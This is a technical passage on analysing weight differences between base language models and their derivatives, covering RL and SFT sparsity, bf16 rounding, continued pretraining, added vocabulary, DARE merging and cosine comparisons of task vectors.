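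The table also shows that the ranges of unchanged weights for SFT and RL overlap. MiniMath, an SFT model, had 60 percent of its weights unchanged, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-GPG, an RL model, had only 47 percent unchanged. SFT and RL differ strongly on average, but the fraction of weights changed in a single model isn't enough to tell which method produced it.

### Does the training data cause the sparsity?

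Mukherjee and colleagues argue that a model needs to change little when it trains on text to which it already assigns high probability. SFT on only the good answers from the model itself left 91 percent of the weights unchanged, and an iterated version left 69 percent unchanged. DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7 percent unchanged. In their GRPO experiment, a KL penalty made almost no difference to the share of unchanged weights (69.8 percent with it, 68.8 percent without).

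The SFT result is good evidence that the RL objective isn't necessary for a sparse delta. The DPO result is weaker evidence because one of the models, Zephyr-7b-beta, had already gone through SFT on other chat data, and the table doesn't list the checkpoint it was compared with. If that checkpoint was the original base model, SFT could account for most of the changes. The ORPO model in the main table also fits the explanation poorly, because its developers started directly from a base model and trained it on fixed data, and 77 percent of its weights stayed the same.

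*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares SFT and RL with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's probabilities for each token. On Qwen3-8B, SFT left 8 percent of the weights unchanged, variants of on-policy distillation left 49 to 57 percent unchanged, and RL left 77 percent unchanged. Training on the model's own answers therefore goes with fewer changed weights, but it can't be the only factor, since RL also trained the model on its own answers and changed about half as many weights as distillation did.

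### The three-part account by Zhu and colleagues

Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the structure of the pretrained weights, the precision of bf16, and a limit on how much each training step changes the model's outputs.

They argue that on-policy RL keeps each step's KL divergence small because it reweights answers the model already gives, even without an explicit KL penalty. For a small weight update Δ, the divergence is approximately

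½ ΔᵀFΔ

where the matrix F, called the Fisher information, describes how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights. If the divergence is at most K, and F is at least μ in every direction that the update uses, then

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

The bound is loose when the outputs barely respond to some of the directions, since μ is then tiny. It also covers only one step, so the weights can move much farther over a long run. The second formula applies to any training step with a small KL divergence, including an SFT step, so the difference between RL and SFT depends on how large K is in practice.

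According to the second part of the account, the pretrained weights steer these limited updates away from directions in which the model is sensitive. RL should therefore change the leading singular directions little and alter the same places in the weights in every run from the same base. The third part is that rounding hides the smallest updates, which makes the pattern look sparser than it is.

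Zhu and colleagues tested whether different RL runs change the same weights by comparing five models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they divided the number of weights changed in both by the number changed in at least one. In block 13, this overlap was about 0.58 for most modules, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along rows of the query, key and value matrices and along columns of the output projection. Similar stripes appeared in Llama and Mistral models.

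They also found that RL rotated the leading singular subspaces less than SFT did and changed the singular values less. In the on-policy distillation paper, the relative shift in singular values was around 0.001 for SFT, 0.0001 for on-policy distillation and 0.00001 for RL.

### Evidence that bf16 creates the sparsity

The clearest evidence about why some weights stay unchanged comes from experiments that change the step size or the number format. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity in the runs by Zhu and colleagues. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, the models performed identically but had no sparsity.

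In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 percent of weights received a non-zero gradient in individual steps, yet about 99 percent kept the same bf16 value afterward. This contradicts the suggestion by Mukherjee and colleagues that around 70 percent of the weights in their PRIME run remained untouched throughout training. Those weights probably moved in the float32 copy, but too little to change the bf16 values in the checkpoints.

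Zhu and colleagues object that precision alone can't explain the sparsity, because the training software keeps its optimiser state in float32. But as shown earlier, steps that add up in float32 can still be too small in total to change the saved value.

The part of an update that bf16 rounding discards can greatly affect behaviour. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles. One step at a learning rate of 0.000001 raised the float32 model's accuracy on 64 test puzzles from 17 to 84 percent. The version rounded to bf16 stayed at 19 percent for three successive steps.

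### How much rounding explains by itself

A simple calculation shows what rounding alone would produce. Suppose the base weights and the trained updates both follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations w and m, and the updates have nothing to do with the sizes of the weights. On average, half a bf16 step is about 0.28 percent of a weight, so the share of weights that stay the same is approximately

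(2/π) arctan(0.0028 w/m)

For w = 0.02 and an RL run of 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001, m is about 0.00003 if the updates have random signs, and two thirds of the weights stay the same. In the earlier SFT example with random signs, m was 0.00032 and only 11 percent of the weights stayed the same. Both results are close to what researchers find in real models, although the formula contains nothing specific to RL or SFT.

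The same assumptions predict how often separate runs change the same positions. Rounding hides updates to large weights more often than updates to small ones, and every run from a given base starts with the same small weights. The next table compares predictions from these assumptions with published measurements. For the last three rows, the calculation assumes "low-magnitude" means the smallest 30 percent of weights.

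| Measurement | By chance | Rounding alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between five RL models (Zhu and colleagues, query matrix) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Changed positions that a run with another seed also changed (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 37% | 63% | 61% |
| Share of changes in low-magnitude weights, RL (*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*) | 30% | 75% | 73% |
| Same, on-policy distillation | 30% | 54% | 54% |
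| Same, SFT | 30% | 32% | 32% |

Rounding accounts for most of the overlap between the five models and nearly all the other patterns in the table. It could also explain why the overlap was lost in two layers that Zhu and colleagues rotated or shuffled before training. They took this loss as strong causal evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates. But rotating or shuffling the layers also moved the small weights to new positions, so the overlap would have fallen to chance even if nothing had steered the updates.

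Another of their experiments has the same problem. RL made the slowest progress when they trained only the "principal" weights, the positions with the largest values after keeping only the leading singular directions. These weights tend to be large, so bf16 hides more of their updates. Training roughly 70 percent of the weights, chosen to favour small and non-principal ones, worked about as well as training all of them.

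This objection applies less to a test with PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the leading singular directions. PiSSA gave no clear benefit over ordinary LoRA in RL and often collapsed at high learning rates. However, its two thin matrices usually start larger than LoRA's, so the same learning rate can produce a larger update.

Retraining experiments also don't establish that RL depends on one special set of weights. Mukherjee and colleagues froze all the weights that had not changed, retrained, and got equal or better test scores. This would be expected if the updates to those weights had been too small for bf16 to record anyway. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), training random subsets of 1 percent of the weights or fewer also matched or beat full RL.

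The stripes and the smaller rotations are better evidence that the pretrained structure matters. But stripes can come from rows with unusually small base weights, and a smaller delta tends to rotate the singular vectors less. Zhu and colleagues compared an SFT model and an RL model with similar mathematics performance, but a stronger test would compare deltas of equal norm, for example by scaling down the SFT delta before measuring the rotation.

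On current evidence, small updates and bf16 rounding explain the sparsity, and low learning rates are a major reason the updates are small. Training on the model's own answers may also contribute. Developers can't simply choose higher learning rates, because RL is less stable than SFT. In Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs, training became unstable above a learning rate of about 0.000005. Sparse deltas are therefore common after ordinary RL, even though they aren't inherent to RL.

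### Which layers change

The layer profiles in *Sparsity Curse* come from models with 7 billion parameters. The paper places most RL changes in the "intermediate layers" but also reports that the amount of change in these layers is stable across depth. "Intermediate" seems to mean all the transformer layers between the embedding and the output head, rather than just those near the middle of the network. This reading agrees with the even spread that Mukherjee and colleagues found across transformer layers.

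The papers disagree about the weights outside those layers. Wu and colleagues found that RL rarely changed the embedding or the output head and almost never changed the normalisation weights. But *AuroraRL* (2026), which describes a system for RL across distant computers, reports that the small share of changed weights is spread uniformly over all weight tensors. This would mean that normalisation weights change as often as the others, which is hard to reconcile with the other two papers. The results for the embedding and output head may just differ between models and datasets.

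SFT changed the output head substantially in the models that Wu and colleagues studied, so this matrix may help distinguish SFT from RL. The difference may arise because RL often trains on answers that the model already gives high probability. The gradients for most other tokens in the output head are then tiny, and a small constant in AdamW's formula suppresses extremely small gradients. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. The output head is much less useful for distinguishing SFT from RL in a model that shares it with the embedding.

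### When an ordinary RL model won't look sparse

Longer runs and higher learning rates change more weights. In the PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell during training and levelled off near 80 percent by the looser test. Wu and colleagues also saw this share fall gradually during PPO training of models with 1 and 4 billion parameters.

The optimiser also affects how many weights change. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) compared AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which, unlike AdamW, doesn't enlarge the steps of weights with small gradients. SGD performed surprisingly well in RL and changed far fewer weights, so a model trained with it could look almost unchanged compared with one trained with AdamW.

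The export format can also change the delta. Gao and Gao found that the float32 weights held by the optimiser could score 12 to 50 points below the bf16 version of the same weights, which is used to generate answers. A float32 release needs rounding to bf16 before the comparison, as described earlier.

Gao and Gao recommend stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. A weight near 0.02 that moved by 0.00002 would keep its value under ordinary rounding, but would change by a full bf16 step about one time in six under stochastic rounding. In the example with 1,000 updates, stochastic rounding would raise the fraction of changed weights from 33 to about 41 percent, according to the bell-curve calculation. The extra changes would be mostly noise, so their positions and signs would be poor evidence of what the model learned.

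### What to expect after SFT, DPO and on-policy RL

The ranges below apply when both files are in bf16 and each model is compared with its immediate parent. They come from published examples, and other models may fall outside them.

| Last training stage | Unchanged weights | Other expected features |
|---|---|---|
| Full SFT on outside text | Usually 0.6–19%, with exceptions as high as 60% | Changes throughout the transformer layers, often in the output head too |
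| SFT on the model's own selected answers | 69–91% (looser test) | Can resemble RL |
| DPO and related methods | Usually 50–88% | Changes spread over all layers |
| On-policy distillation | 49–57% | Rotation between that of SFT and RL |
| On-policy RL | Usually 36–92% | Small rotation, few changes in normalisation weights |

Small rotations and nearly unchanged singular values don't distinguish a DPO model from an on-policy RL model. Zhu and colleagues found both features in DPO and SimPO models too, and in RL models trained to use tools or search the web.

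If someone describes a model as trained by RL directly from a base model, but nearly every weight has changed, an undisclosed SFT stage is one likely explanation. The examiner should first check for a wrong parent model, a float32 file, an unusually high learning rate or a very long run. If most matrices kept 70 percent of their weights unchanged but one kept almost none, low learning rates and rounding would not easily explain the difference unless that matrix had much smaller base weights.

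Most released chat and reasoning models combine SFT with DPO or RL. When such a model is compared with its original base, the changes from SFT can hide those from the later stages, as they did in Klear-Reasoner-8B. Suppose SFT moved the weights by an RMS average of 0.00032 and RL then moved them by 0.00003 in an unrelated direction. RL would raise the norm of the total delta by only 0.4 percent, and the share of unchanged weights would stay at about 11 percent. A profile that looks like SFT therefore doesn't show whether RL followed.

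## What continued pretraining and new vocabulary leave

Continued pretraining can change a model's weights so much that they hardly resemble the base model's, or by no more than is usual for an instruct model. The range is this wide because the term covers both runs of a few hundred steps and runs on trillions of tokens.

### Why the weights can move so far

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) found in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* that models adapt better to new data if the trainer raises the learning rate from its low final value to near its original peak and then lowers it again. A higher peak improves adaptation but increases forgetting.

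The table compares the earlier SFT example with a hypothetical continued pretraining run. At 4 million tokens per step, the pretraining run would cover 400 billion tokens.

| | SFT | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate, falling linearly to zero | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Steps | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| Movement if steps have random signs | 0.00032 | 0.018 |
| Relative to a weight of 0.02 | 1.6% | 91% |
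| Shrinkage from a weight decay of 0.1 | 0.15% | 39% |

Weight decay barely matters in SFT, but over a long training run it would remove a large part of every starting weight if the gradients didn't restore it. After such a run, the final weights can depend as much on the new training as on the base model.

A Tibetan adaptation of Qwen2.5-3B allows a rough check of this estimate. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining on 200,000 Tibetan texts and then ran SFT on 50,000 examples. The first stage used five times the learning rate and, if each text was one training example, twice as many steps. If the signs of the updates were random, it should therefore have moved the weights about 7 times as far (5 × √2). The average norm of the delta was 2.29 for the first stage and 0.358 for the second, a ratio of 6.4.

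The new data also matters. Unfamiliar text may make successive AdamW steps point in more similar directions, though it probably doesn't make individual steps larger. To limit forgetting, Ibrahim and colleagues mixed in original data, using 5 percent when moving between two English datasets and 25 percent when moving from English to German. This may also keep the weights closer to the base model's.

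### The Coder and Math versions of Qwen2.5

The largest published changes are in the four Coder and Math models that Wang compared with their Qwen2.5 bases. Their average cosine similarities to the base weights are 0.53 to 0.75, compared with about 0.99 or more for instruct models. These cosines are more reliable than the paper's distances, which are scaled inconsistently. If the base and fine-tuned weights have equal norms, the cosines imply relative changes from 70 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B to 97 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B at 77 percent.

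Wang also tested whether the weights between a derivative and its base give a working model. For one block at a time, the test mixes the two sets of weights,

W(α) = αW(base) + (1 − α)W(derivative)

and raises α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, leaving the rest of the derivative alone. At each step, Wang measured the next-token loss on about 12,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. A second version mixes all the blocks at once. The table gives the largest rise above the derivative's own loss, in nats.

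| Derivative | One block | All blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Four instruct models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | 0.0062 or less | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 2.76 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.52 | 7.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 9.09 | 6.73 |

A model that gave all of Qwen's roughly 152,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 11.9 nats, so a rise of 9 nats means the Coder model has almost stopped working. In both specialised models, the first block was the worst.

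Wang concludes that continued pretraining produces a separate population of models. However, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lies between the two groups, so a large rise doesn't prove that a model went through continued pretraining. Of the two specialised models, the Math model is farther from the base, but only 10 of its 28 blocks raised the loss by more than 0.1 nats, compared with 27 of 28 in the Coder model.

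The path that mixes all the blocks seems to end with the base's blocks between the derivative's embedding and output head, rather than at the complete base model. Wang describes mixing only the blocks, and if the path did end at the base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B would predict Wikipedia text more than 7 nats worse than its mathematical derivative, which is hard to believe of a general model. Part of the rise in loss may then come from blocks receiving vectors from an embedding they weren't trained with, which would also explain why the first block is the worst.

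The test also lacks a control. Replacing a block with one whose weights differ by 77 percent could ruin a model whatever caused the difference. A random change of the same size would show how much of the rise is due to the size of the change alone. All four derivatives come from the Qwen2.5 family, and Wang leaves comparable tests on Llama, Mistral and Gemma to future work.

### Smaller domain adaptations

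Most continued pretraining runs outside large laboratories are far shorter. In *OPTIMER*, Song and Utiyama (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B separately on Japanese, Chinese, English, mathematics and code, using a billion tokens for each. In *Climate-ModernBERT*, Yu, Raj and colleagues (2026) adapted ModernBERT, an encoder with 150 million parameters, to climate texts from the web, academic sources and a language model.

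The climate models' deltas had a norm of about 43 per layer for the web corpus and about 16 for each of the other two. A ModernBERT layer has about 5 million weights, so these norms correspond to RMS changes of 0.019 and 0.007. The table compares these changes with the random-sign estimate for each run. The step counts come from the reported data and batch sizes. The measured value for Tibetan is for the embedding, which changed most.

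| Run | Peak rate | Steps | Estimated RMS change | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, one dataset | 0.00004 | 2,000 | 0.0011 | |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Tibetan | 0.00005 | 1,600 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 |
| ModernBERT, synthetic texts | 0.0003 | 180 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| ModernBERT, academic texts | 0.0003 | 1,600 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| ModernBERT, web texts | 0.0003 | 6,400 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

The estimates are crude but mostly close, except for the synthetic corpus. Training on it moved the weights more than twice as far as expected from random signs, perhaps because six passes over a small, uniform collection kept pushing them in similar directions.

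If the base weights have an RMS of 0.02, the first two runs changed them by about 6 to 8 percent. Ordinary instruct models in Wang's main comparison changed by under 1 percent to about 16 percent, so a short run of continued pretraining at a moderate learning rate can change the weights by as much as SFT does. On the same assumption, the climate models changed by 35 and 96 percent, but a small encoder may well have larger base weights, which would lower these percentages.

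*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) found that SFT changed the weights of the Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 7B by 15 to 16 percent, while two long stretches of pretraining changed the base model's weights by 37 to 38 percent. A relative change of 15 percent is therefore weak evidence of undisclosed continued pretraining, at least without other clean derivatives of the same base for comparison.

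The size of a model's weight change was also a poor guide to how much the model helped on the task. Yu and colleagues averaged the weights of the three climate models, then repeated the averaging with each model left out in turn. Leaving out the academic model lowered the average score by 4.0 points, while leaving out the web model, whose weights had moved almost three times as far, lowered it by 1.5.

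Continued pretraining normally changes nearly every stored weight, but many can stay the same if the training software keeps the weights only in bf16, without a float32 copy in which small steps can add up. Shiromani calculates that in such a setup, at a learning rate of 0.00005, 36 to 46 percent of the weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B could never change, because each step is too small to alter their stored value. A model with many unchanged weights may therefore still have been trained at a fairly high learning rate.

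### Parents and merges of domain models

A domain model may not have been trained from the published base. Yu and colleagues started from a ModernBERT checkpoint saved before the final learning rate decay, whereas most users download the version saved after it. Subtracting the published weights from the climate model's would mix the effects of climate training with those of the final stage of general pretraining. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that DeepSeek made a similar choice when it continued pretraining a DeepSeek-V2 model on 6 trillion tokens.

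A model's name can also be misleading about its parent. *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* (Siriwardhana, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on 20 billion tokens of American financial filings and released as Llama-3-SEC-Base. Its parent is Meta's instruct model, so subtracting the Llama 3 base would include all of Meta's post-training in the delta.

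The team also merged the result with the instruct model to recover lost abilities. The merge weighted the financial model's MLP matrices at 0.25 at both ends of the network and 0.5 in the middle. The weight on its attention matrices fell to zero at the output end. Such weights can make the delta largest in the middle layers even if training changed all layers equally.

### Why DARE failed on these deltas

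DARE, which deletes a random share p of a delta's entries and enlarges the rest, works well on many SFT models. The paper that introduced it also described a failure with a code model fine-tuned from CodeLlama, which Meta had made by continuing to pretrain Llama 2. DARE worked on the code model's delta from CodeLlama but failed on its delta from Llama 2, which includes the continued pretraining.

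Simple arithmetic explains most of this. The random deletions add an error with a norm of about

‖ΔW‖ × √(p/(1 − p))

At p = 0.9, the error is three times the delta. For an instruct model with a relative change of 1.5 percent, that is 4.5 percent of the original weights' norm, which a model can often tolerate. For a relative change of 77 percent, the error is 231 percent of that norm.

Direction matters as well as size. Shiromani measures how much a delta changes the model's output probabilities compared with the same delta after randomising the sign of every entry. If this ratio is ρ, the disturbance that DARE causes, as a share of the delta's own effect on the outputs, is about

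p / ((1 − p)ρ)

The ratio was 0.87 for weight changes over stretches of pretraining, so these changes affected the outputs slightly less than the same changes with randomised signs did. The table applies the formula to Shiromani's averages for several training stages.

| Stage | ρ | Disturbance at p = 0.5 | Disturbance at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining | 0.87 | 1.1 | 10 |
| SFT (Olmo 3) | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
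| RL directly from the base | 616 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| DPO | 1,702 | 0.0006 | 0.005 |

Deleting half of a pretraining delta would disturb the outputs about as much as the whole delta changed them. The formula assumes small changes, and Shiromani found it accurate to within a factor of about two wherever DARE works, so the value of 10 indicates only that DARE would fail. The Olmo 3 SFT deltas are unusually large. In Shiromani's own SFT runs, the comparable ratio against a purely random change fell as the weights moved farther from the base model, which fits DARE's success on lighter fine-tunes.

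Smaller continued pretraining deltas seem to survive DARE. Song and Utiyama used DARE to combine their Gemma deltas with the delta of the instruct model. With equal weights for every delta, the merged models' average scores were within 2 points of those of models trained on the mixed data. Yu and colleagues' merged climate models scored 74.7 at p = 0.5 and 74.3 at p = 0.7, compared with 73.5 for the unadapted model. But they fine-tuned every merged model on each test's training data before testing it, which could have repaired some of the damage.

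In 2024, the DARE team responded to the failure with another merging method, WIDEN. It separates each weight matrix into the lengths and directions of its columns and measures how far both have moved from the base. It then ranks these changes within each model and uses the ranks to set each column's contribution to the merge, so that a heavily trained model doesn't dominate just because all its weights moved farther. The team tested WIDEN by merging a chat version of Qwen1.5 with Sailor, a Qwen1.5 derivative with continued pretraining on Southeast Asian languages.

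### Adapting to a language without adding tokens

Qwen2.5's tokenizer already covers Tibetan script, so Chen and colleagues didn't need to add tokens. They found the largest delta norms in the embedding and output head, followed by gate projections in the middle and later layers. They conclude that the adaptation concentrates there, but they didn't correct for matrix size. The embedding of Qwen2.5-3B has about 14 times as many weights as a gate projection, so its delta would have about 3.7 times the norm even if every weight in both changed by the same amount.

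Because Qwen2.5-3B ties its embedding and output head by default, the two largest entries are also the same matrix counted twice, unless the trainers separated them. (The paper's abstract calls the model Qwen3-4B, but its count of 435 arrays fits Qwen2.5-3B, with 36 layers of 12 arrays and three others.)

Chen and colleagues also report a correlation of nearly 1 between the layer-by-layer changes after continued pretraining and after SFT, and infer that SFT reinforced the earlier changes. But if they measured both from the original base, the second set of changes includes the first, which almost guarantees such a correlation. The average norms suggest that the two stages changed the weights in unrelated directions. The measured average for the total change is 2.33, and unrelated directions would give about √(2.29² + 0.358²), or 2.32. If both stages had pushed in the same direction, the average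 would be 2.29 + 0.358, or about 2.65.

### Matching rows after a vocabulary change

Developers often add tokens for a new language because a tokenizer built mainly on English splits other scripts into many short pieces. Chinese-LLaMA, a 2023 adaptation of Meta's first LLaMA models, enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 49,953 tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the embedding and the output head each gained 73.5 million weights (17,953 rows of 4,096).

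A plain subtraction of the enlarged matrices stops with an error. Cutting off the extra rows at the end works for Chinese-LLaMA, whose developers put the new tokens after the old ones. It goes wrong if a developer rebuilt the tokenizer, removed unused tokens or inserted new ones in the middle. Matching by text is safe in all these cases:

1. Load both tokenizers and list the text and row number of every token.
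2. Write the text in one form. Some tokenizers mark the start of a word with "▁" and others with "Ġ".
3. Pair the rows whose tokens have the same text, and subtract the base's row from the derivative's.
4. Put the rows without a partner in a separate list.
5. Use the same pairs for the output head.

In a small example of what can happen without this matching, the base model has four tokens, each with a vector of two numbers. The developer inserts the Spanish word "gato" as the second token, and training changes only the vector for "cat", by 0.01.

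| Row | Base | Derivative | Size of the difference, by row number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the (0.3, 0.4) | the (0.3, 0.4) | 0 |
| 1 | cat (0.5, 0) | gato (0.1, 0.3) | 0.50 |
| 2 | sat (0, 0.5) | cat (0.5, 0.01) | 0.70 |
| 3 | mat (−0.4, 0.3) | sat (0, 0.5) | 0.45 |
| 4 | | mat (−0.4, 0.3) | |

The base model's embedding has a norm of 1. Matching rows by number gives a relative change of 97 percent, which wrongly suggests that most of the embedding was replaced. Matching them by token text gives 1 percent, all of it in the row for "cat". A plot of the differences by row number shows when rows have been mismatched this way, because the differences are tiny up to the first inserted token and very large after it.

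### How new rows start

A row added for a new token has no counterpart in the base model, so its delta is undefined. Setting the missing base row to zero would count the entire new vector as a change. It is better to leave new rows out of the relative change and compare them with their probable initial values.

Trainers commonly fill a new row with small random numbers, with the average of all the old rows (sometimes with random noise added), or with the average of the rows for the pieces the old tokenizer splits the token into. In the example, suppose a larger old vocabulary had split "gato" into "ga", with the vector (0.3, 0.1), and "to", with (−0.1, 0.5). Their average is (0.1, 0.3), the same as the vector in the table, so training hasn't moved this row yet.

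This check can reveal how the developer first filled the rows, because rare tokens may receive little or no training. If many new rows are identical, the developer probably filled them with one average, and training never changed them. New rows also tend to start out shorter than old ones, because the average of k unrelated vectors of equal length is 1/√k times as long. Short new rows are therefore normal, especially for rare tokens.

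### What staged training leaves

Developers who add tokens often train the new embedding rows before the rest of the model, so that poor starting vectors don't disturb the layers. For the 7-billion-parameter Chinese-LLaMA, the developers first trained only the embeddings. They then added LoRA to the layers and trained it together with the embeddings and output head. The final delta is therefore large and unrestricted in rank in the embeddings and head, but low-rank in the layers.

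The table shows what common choices should leave in a checkpoint.

| What the developer trained | Old rows of the embedding | Matrices in the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new rows | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The whole embedding | Changed | Unchanged |
| The embedding, then LoRA | Changed | Low-rank changes in the targeted modules |
| The layers, with the embedding frozen | Unchanged | Changed |
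| Everything | Changed | Changed |

Song and Utiyama's Gemma models belong in the fourth row because the team froze the embeddings. A large change that appears only in the embeddings or only in the layers can therefore be a normal result of staged or partial training. The model card should mention the stages, and if it doesn't, this pattern is a good reason to ask the developer.

### Profiling an embedding row by row

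After matching the rows, one can sort the old ones by relative change and list them with their tokens. In a model adapted to Tibetan, the rows for Tibetan characters and punctuation should change a lot, and those for English words or program code should change less. The difference should be clearer in a separate embedding than in one that shares its weights with the output head.

Adding tokens also changes which old embedding rows are trained. Once the tokenizer has a token for a whole Chinese word, it no longer splits that word into the old pieces, so those pieces occur less often. Their rows may change less than you would expect from training on Chinese text.

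In a plot of each row's change against its token's frequency in text like the claimed training data, most rows should follow a broad trend. Rows far above the trend are worth checking individually because they may belong to chat markers or to tokens the developer has repurposed. The tokenizer files usually show such changes.

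## Comparing the directions of several fine-tunes

Two fine-tunes of the same base can have identical size profiles but change the weights in unrelated directions. In the 2×2 example from the first section, the first row of the delta is 0.03, 0.04. Suppose another fine-tune's delta has 0.04, −0.03 in that row and zeros below. It has the same Frobenius norm, relative change, changed fraction and singular value. But the products of matching entries, 0.0012 and −0.0012, sum to zero, so the two deltas have a cosine similarity of zero.

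Most of the earlier cosines compared two full sets of weights, so the base model they share largely determined the result. Subtracting the base weights removes this common part, so cosines between the resulting differences (deltas) can fall anywhere from −1 to 1.

### Task vectors

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors, which are whole-model deltas treated as single long vectors. Ilharco's group found little alignment between the task vectors of different tasks, according to Qi and colleagues. If θ₀ is the base model's weights and δ is a task vector, θ₀ + δ gives the fine-tuned model's weights. People also use task vectors to make new models without further training, adding two to combine skills (θ₀ + δ₁ + δ₂) or subtracting one to weaken whatever behaviour it added (θ₀ − δ).

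Cao and colleagues computed a task vector by subtracting the weights of the Llama 3 base model from those of its instruct version, then added it to the Llama 3.1 base model. At 8 billion parameters, the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 32.3 to 72.3, slightly above the 71.5 of Meta's Llama 3.1 instruct model. The score on API-Bank, a test of tool use, rose from 24.8 to only 51.9, compared with 82.1 for Meta's model.

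An uploader could present such a model as a new fine-tune. The delta's size profile would look ordinary because the delta came from ordinary training, but its cosine with the Llama 3 instruct delta would be 1 apart from rounding. Scaling a task vector by a positive factor also gives a cosine of 1 with the original. Negating it gives a cosine of −1 without changing any of the delta's norms or singular values. The sum of two unrelated task vectors of equal length has a cosine of 0.71 with each.

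The whole-model cosine is a weighted sum of the cosines of the individual matrices, and a matrix with 1 percent of the energy in both deltas can add at most 0.01 to it. A separate cosine for each layer and module, as in a delta profile, is therefore better.

### What counts as close to zero

If the N entries of two deltas are independent, their cosine is typically around 1/√N. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that is 1/4,096, or 0.00024. Even a cosine of 0.05 is about 200 times the chance level there, so the two deltas almost certainly have something in common.

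The fine-tunes may have only trivial things in common, though. The formula assumes that every entry can differ freely, and the chance level is higher when some entries can't.

| What two otherwise unrelated deltas share | Numbers free to differ | Typical cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,096 × 4,096 | 0.00024 |
| The matrix A of a rank-16 LoRA | 4,096 × 16 | 0.004 |
| One input direction that carries the whole delta | 4,096 | 0.016 |

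Two LoRA runs with the same random seed start from the same A matrix, which may change little in a short run. Full fine-tunes can share input directions because their layers receive similar activations regardless of the task.

Qi and colleagues calculate a chance level for each pair of models from random deltas of the same shapes. This corrects for matrix size but not for shared inputs. A stricter control compares each matrix's delta in one model with the delta of the same module in a different layer of the other. This keeps the real structure of both deltas but removes most reasons for them to point in similar directions.

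### Fine-tunes on the same data and on different data

Cao and colleagues compared the deltas of several Llama derivatives. The deltas of the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 instruct models resembled each other, while the deltas of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models and of a medical model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, were nearly orthogonal to both. They attribute the resemblance to shared training data. This is plausible, but Meta hasn't published its post-training data, and its two models probably share much of their training method too. They also don't report how much similarity to expect by chance, so the values they describe as "close to zero" could include ones such as 0.05.

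In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with different losses on the same collection of answers. A stronger model had written four answers to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems. All runs used rank-32 LoRA on the attention matrices. For each delta, the last column gives the smallest principal angle between its ten leading output directions and those of the SFT delta, as a median over 144 matrices.

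| Loss | Use of the answers | Cosine with SFT | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | Correct answers only | 0.977 | 7° |
| RIFT | All answers, weighted by reward | 0.967 | 8° |
| Offline GRPO | All answers, weighted by advantage within the group | about 0.74 | 19° |
| DFT | All answers, each token weighted by its current probability | 0.572 | 27° |
| DPO | Pairs of a correct and a wrong answer | about 0.06 | 55° |

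Dropping the wrong answers or giving them less weight hardly changed the direction. Nikolich and colleagues describe offline GRPO's update as 67 percent orthogonal to the SFT direction. That figure is a share of the update's norm and follows from the cosine of 0.74 between the two, since √(1 − 0.74²) = 0.67. The orthogonal part makes up 45 percent of the squared norm.

The DPO result is harder to interpret because that run used a learning rate ten times lower and only about 1,800 pairs, compared with about 75,000 answers for the other losses. Two SFT runs that differed only by a factor of ten in learning rate had a cosine of about 0.55 between their deltas, so the lower rate could explain part of DPO's low cosine.

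Nikolich and colleagues also trained with GRPO on answers the model wrote during the run (online GRPO), and the cosine between this update and the SFT update was only 0.025. The update from DAPO, a similar online method, had a cosine of −0.16 with the online GRPO update. That is much further from zero than chance would produce and means the two updates partly opposed each other, although the paper calls them near-orthogonal.

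### Why the random seed matters for LoRA

All the runs in the table started from the same random LoRA matrices. When Nikolich and colleagues trained with the same loss but two different seeds, the cosine was 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. A different seed therefore changed the delta's direction more than replacing SFT with RFT did.

The leading output directions from the two seeds were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.99, but the leading input directions had a cosine of only 0.07. When one direction dominates each delta, the cosine between the deltas is the product of these two numbers, 0.99 × 0.07 = 0.07, which matches the value measured at the lowest rate. The random initialization of A determines which input directions an adapter can use early in training, so a different seed leads to different input directions. The two solutions still seem to do the same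 thing, because averaging their deltas raised the loss by only 0.004.

Developers who train LoRA models separately rarely use the same seed. For their models, the output directions of the deltas are more informative than the cosine of the whole deltas, and a cosine of 0.97 is far too much to expect from two runs on the same data.

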